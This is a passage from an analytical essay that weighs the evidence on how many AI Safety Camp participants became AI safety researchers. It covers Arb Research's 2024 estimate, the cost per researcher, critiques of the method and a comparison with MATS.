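The main attempt to answer this came from the research firm Arb, which the organisers hired in 2023. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, assumed that the camp's largest effect was to add researchers to the field. They reasoned from a model in which a field's output is the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their productivity and how well they are matched to projects. Only the number can grow without limit. That matters in the long run, but it is little help in judging a camp of a few dozen people, because in the same model making everyone 1 per cent more productive adds as much as having 1 per cent more researchers.

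Holton and Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 participants in AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. All three editions took place online, and enough time had passed for people to publish. (AI Safety Camp's statistics list only 91 people for these editions, so Arb must have counted differently.) They found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any work that followed from it. Eight of the 21 had no earlier research experience in AI or a related field, so they had plausibly changed course because of the camp.

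They also surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

| Evidence of conversion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Same, with no earlier research experience in the area | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
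| Called the camp pivotal, out of those who replied | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| Called the camp pivotal, out of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Holton and Yagudin thought 16.7 per cent was probably too high, because people with strong feelings about the camp are more likely to answer a survey. The 1.6 per cent figure would be right only if the camp converted nobody among the 225 people who didn't reply, so it is closer to a minimum than an estimate. They judged 7.9 per cent the most reasonable figure and widened it to 5 to 10 per cent. Holton gave this range a 70 per cent chance of being right if the camp continued in the same form.

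Holton's range is probably too narrow. Eight cases among 101 people give a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 15 per cent. The 70 per cent interval is about 5 to 11 per cent, almost exactly his range. He therefore allowed for chance in who attended, but for hardly any error in judging whose careers the camp had changed.

Such errors could go in either direction. Someone with no research experience who publishes two years after the camp may just have been a student reaching the usual stage for a first paper. The method can also miss people who entered the field by continuing their camp project, and engineers and policy staff who publish nothing. Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the safety organisation Apollo Research, commented on one of AI Safety Camp's appeals that his project at AISC6 had got him into the field and still influenced his work. He knew of no other formal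 programme that could have replaced the camp for him.

AISC6 turned most applicants away, and Arb could have used them as a comparison group by checking how many later published. The people the camp accepted were presumably stronger on average, so the difference in publication rates would have given a rough upper limit on what the camp added.

If the 5 to 10 per cent rate holds for all of the roughly 250 participants in the first eight editions, 12 to 25 of them became AI safety researchers because of the camps. The wider range of 4 to 15 per cent gives 10 to 37. AISC9 and AISC10 had another 333 participants, but nobody has measured what share of participants become researchers because of the newer format.

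Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading for AI safety already, and the number of clear exceptions surprised him. He and Yagudin named Fabien Roger, who had gone to work at the safety organisation Redwood Research, as a typical example from the eight. They chose Gavin Leech, a PhD student in AI at Bristol, as a typical example from the survey.

Leech, one of the few people who called the camp pivotal, is also a co-founder of Arb, the firm that assessed it. (Holton and Yagudin give the number of people who called it pivotal as four in one place and five in another.) Leech and Yagudin, Arb's directors, had both attended the camp and had friends among its alumni, and the organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the study. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the organisers could comment on the report before publication. These ties matter more for the decision about which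 13 people to remove than for the count of 21, which others could repeat from public records.

### The cost of a new researcher

Holton and Yagudin estimated the cost using yearly budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 and assuming that 5 to 10 of 100 participants would become researchers.

| Yearly budget | 5 new researchers | 10 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

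In their summary they reported only the middle two figures, $12,000 and $30,000. The organisers repeated these in their request for donations, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, 2024). The middle figures combine the small budget with the low conversion rate and the large budget with the high one, which would be reasonable if spending more raised the rate, but nobody knows whether it does. Most of the extra money would go on stipends, which made up $185,000 of the $313,000 that AI Safety Camp budgeted for a full-sized edition. If stipends mostly went to people who would have taken part and changed careers anyway, the larger budget would produce few extra researchers.

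The conversion rate also comes from past camps, while the budgets were for larger camps that had not yet taken place. AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6 cost about $24,000 in total, or about $3,000 for each of the eight people, though this probably leaves out most of the value of the organisers' time. The $313,000 plan was for 40 project leads and 120 team members, so at 5 to 10 per cent it would produce 8 to 16 researchers, at roughly $20,000 to $39,000 each. This assumes that a much larger camp, with less experienced people choosing the projects, would convert participants at the same rate.

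For comparison, Holton and Yagudin estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's grants that a year of training for a would-be researcher cost $53,000 and a year of an existing researcher's work $80,000. They tentatively concluded that paying to create new researchers was slightly better than funding a typical project. But this depends on whether the field is short of people or money. If it is short of money, new researchers compete with existing ones for the same grants. Holton and Yagudin did not try to settle which was the case.

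The value of a new researcher is even less certain than the cost. In the comments, Holton assumed that each one would work for ten years and cost $30,000, so $1 million would buy 333 years of research. He thought this was similar to the Center for AI Safety's estimate for one of its own courses. Joel Becker pointed out that the Center's model discounts each future year by 20 per cent, so even an endless career is worth only five years, and values an engineer at a tenth of a scientist. Holton then valued ten years of work at 4.5 and ignored the half of alumni he guessed would become engineers. This gave about 75 years, and he added that a three-year delay before people started would halve it. Together, these changes to the assumptions cut his estimate by almost nine-tenths, with no new evidence about the camp.

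### What a count of conversions leaves out

Holton and Yagudin didn't judge the quality of anyone's research, because they thought it too hard to assess. Thomas Kwa, who had read the organisers' appeal, objected that a few researchers account for most of a field's impact, so the total value of alumni's research would be a better measure than their number. Linsefors agreed that this mattered and pointed to the publications of Marius Hobbhahn, an alumnus who co-founded Apollo. She was less sure how many of the most successful alumni would have succeeded without the camp. If one or two people account for most of the value, the estimate of the camp's impact depends heavily on whether those people needed the camp.

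The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected to Holton and Yagudin's approach because he thought the camps had differed too much in format, leadership and participants to be evaluated as one thing. Holton replied that this was why he trusted the figures for AISC4 to AISC6, because those camps were all online and had a more consistent format. But AISC6 differed from the other two in that mentors chose the topics. Leech conceded that the estimate probably didn't apply to other camps and that the report could have emphasised this more.

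Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said that much of the programme's value came from speeding up people who might have entered the field anyway. Arb's method does not count this benefit for the camp. Ariel Gil of AI Standards Lab, for example, guessed that without AISC8 he would have started full-time AI safety work at least a year later. If a converted researcher works for ten years, speeding up ten people by a year adds as much research as one conversion, and the research comes sooner.

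Kidd also thought the field's growth depended largely on people who could plan and lead useful projects. Several alumni of his programme, MATS, had reported that AI Safety Camp helped them learn to do this, and he called it a mistake to leave this benefit out of the estimate. The omission matters more for recent camps, which have had dozens of project leads. Holton liked the idea of a follow-up study. He said he and Yagudin had treated effects they couldn't measure as negligible to keep the estimate conservative. But they had also assumed that the camp did no harm, which makes the estimate less conservative. At least one participant told the organisers that they regretted joining because they could have learned more by doing something else.

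### The comparison with MATS

By 2026 MATS was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. The camp relies on project leads who are less established than MATS's mentors.

Kidd saw the two programmes as part of a pipeline. An introductory course explains the problem, the camp or MATS helps people start working on it, and an employer or grant-maker then takes them on. He wanted donors to judge each programme by how well it did its part, and to give most to the stages that were slowing the rest. Holton and Yagudin had compared the $40,000 cost of creating a researcher with the $80,000 cost of employing one. Kidd thought this was misleading because the field needs both. He thought the main shortage was of training and mentors, not money.

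Linsefors rejected the pipeline model. She said participants arrive at many stages, and someone who leads a project one year may join another person's team the next. Some have jobs and want to try research in their spare time, which a full-time programme doesn't allow. She accepted that MATS attracted stronger people on average, but argued that other kinds of programme were still worth running unless only the most talented people mattered and MATS never rejected anyone worth accepting. Some of the camp's alumni later got into MATS, which she took as proof that the camp could support people MATS did not yet recognise.

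Their later admission to MATS shows that the camp sometimes finds good candidates early, but they might have got in without it. One alumnus, who comments as jacquesthibs, left a job and spent four months learning and working on a camp project. He got to know the research group EleutherAI through the project's mentors and took an introductory safety course at the same time. He then attended two rounds of MATS and received funding for independent research. He credited the camp with getting him started, but several programmes could count him as a success. If each programme counted such a person as one researcher, their combined total would exceed the number of people who had entered the field.

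Leech thought the camp had mainly encouraged him and made him less unsure about whether to try research. He guessed that about a quarter of the people at his camp needed this encouragement, and that it worked 20 times better in person. If so, a rate measured at online camps could be too low for the early ones. He was also wary of comparing the camp with MATS because the camp rejected so few people. From memory, he put the camp's admission rate in 2018 at 80 per cent and MATS's in 2023 at about 3 per cent, although Kidd gave about 15 per cent for MATS. Rejection discourages the hesitant people who most need encouragement, and Leech thought most people who were seriously interested should have some programme open to them. The camp has since become more selective. AISC10 received 405 applications, more than twice its number of participants.

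### What participants said they gained

In early 2022 the independent alignment researcher Charlie Steiner interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. He had thought the camp was mostly useful for showing employers what people could do and for producing research. After the interviews, his impression, given in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022), was that 35 per cent of its value came from letting people test whether the work suited them, 30 per cent from letting them demonstrate their skills and 15 per cent from the research itself.

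Most of the people Steiner met had already spent one to three years thinking about alignment. They often learned more about themselves than about AI, and some decided that the research wasn't for them. He considered this a kind of success. Arb's count doesn't distinguish people who leave the field after a useful trial from people the camp failed to help.

Participants got surprisingly little from mentors, who mostly gave occasional advice and read the final report. Few mentors put in many hours, so this doesn't show that mentoring is useless, but it suggests that later camps lost little when they stopped relying on established mentors. Participants also tended to think they would prefer working online to meeting in person, though they had not tried both.

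Ellen replied that Steiner's weighting matched his own impression of the first five camps, but that contacts had also mattered a great deal to some careers. He argued that trying to do rigorous research together helped people make real progress, even if the results had little value in themselves. The organisers had considered assessing participants so they could recommend the best to senior researchers, but decided against it because people might feel watched and start competing. Linsefors, who found the post much later, said it fitted her own view of the camp very well.

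Arb's survey supports Steiner on the value of having something to show. Of 20 respondents, 14 had listed their camp work on later applications, and two of them thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs.

The camp had the highest average score for usefulness, 3.4 out of 4, in a 2022 survey of alignment resources by Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on the subject. Conversations with researchers and a popular introductory course scored lower. Only people who had spent more than half an hour on a resource could rate it, so the camp's score comes from people who had chosen to attend and been accepted. Professional alignment researchers were more likely to recommend the introductory course than the camp to newcomers.

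### Evidence since 2024

Linsefors had asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and expected the results in a second report. Arb does not appear to have published one. In its 2026 appeal, AI Safety Camp again said that it helped participants find jobs and start organisations, but cited no new estimate of how many had needed its help.

Other programmes have published more recent results, but these don't show how many people became safety researchers because of them either. ARENA, which teaches machine learning skills for safety work, reported that the 26 participants in its mid-2026 London course rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10 on average. MATS received 123 replies to a 2025 survey of its alumni. It warned that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to answer, and that their opinions of how MATS had affected them were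 not a controlled estimate of its effect.
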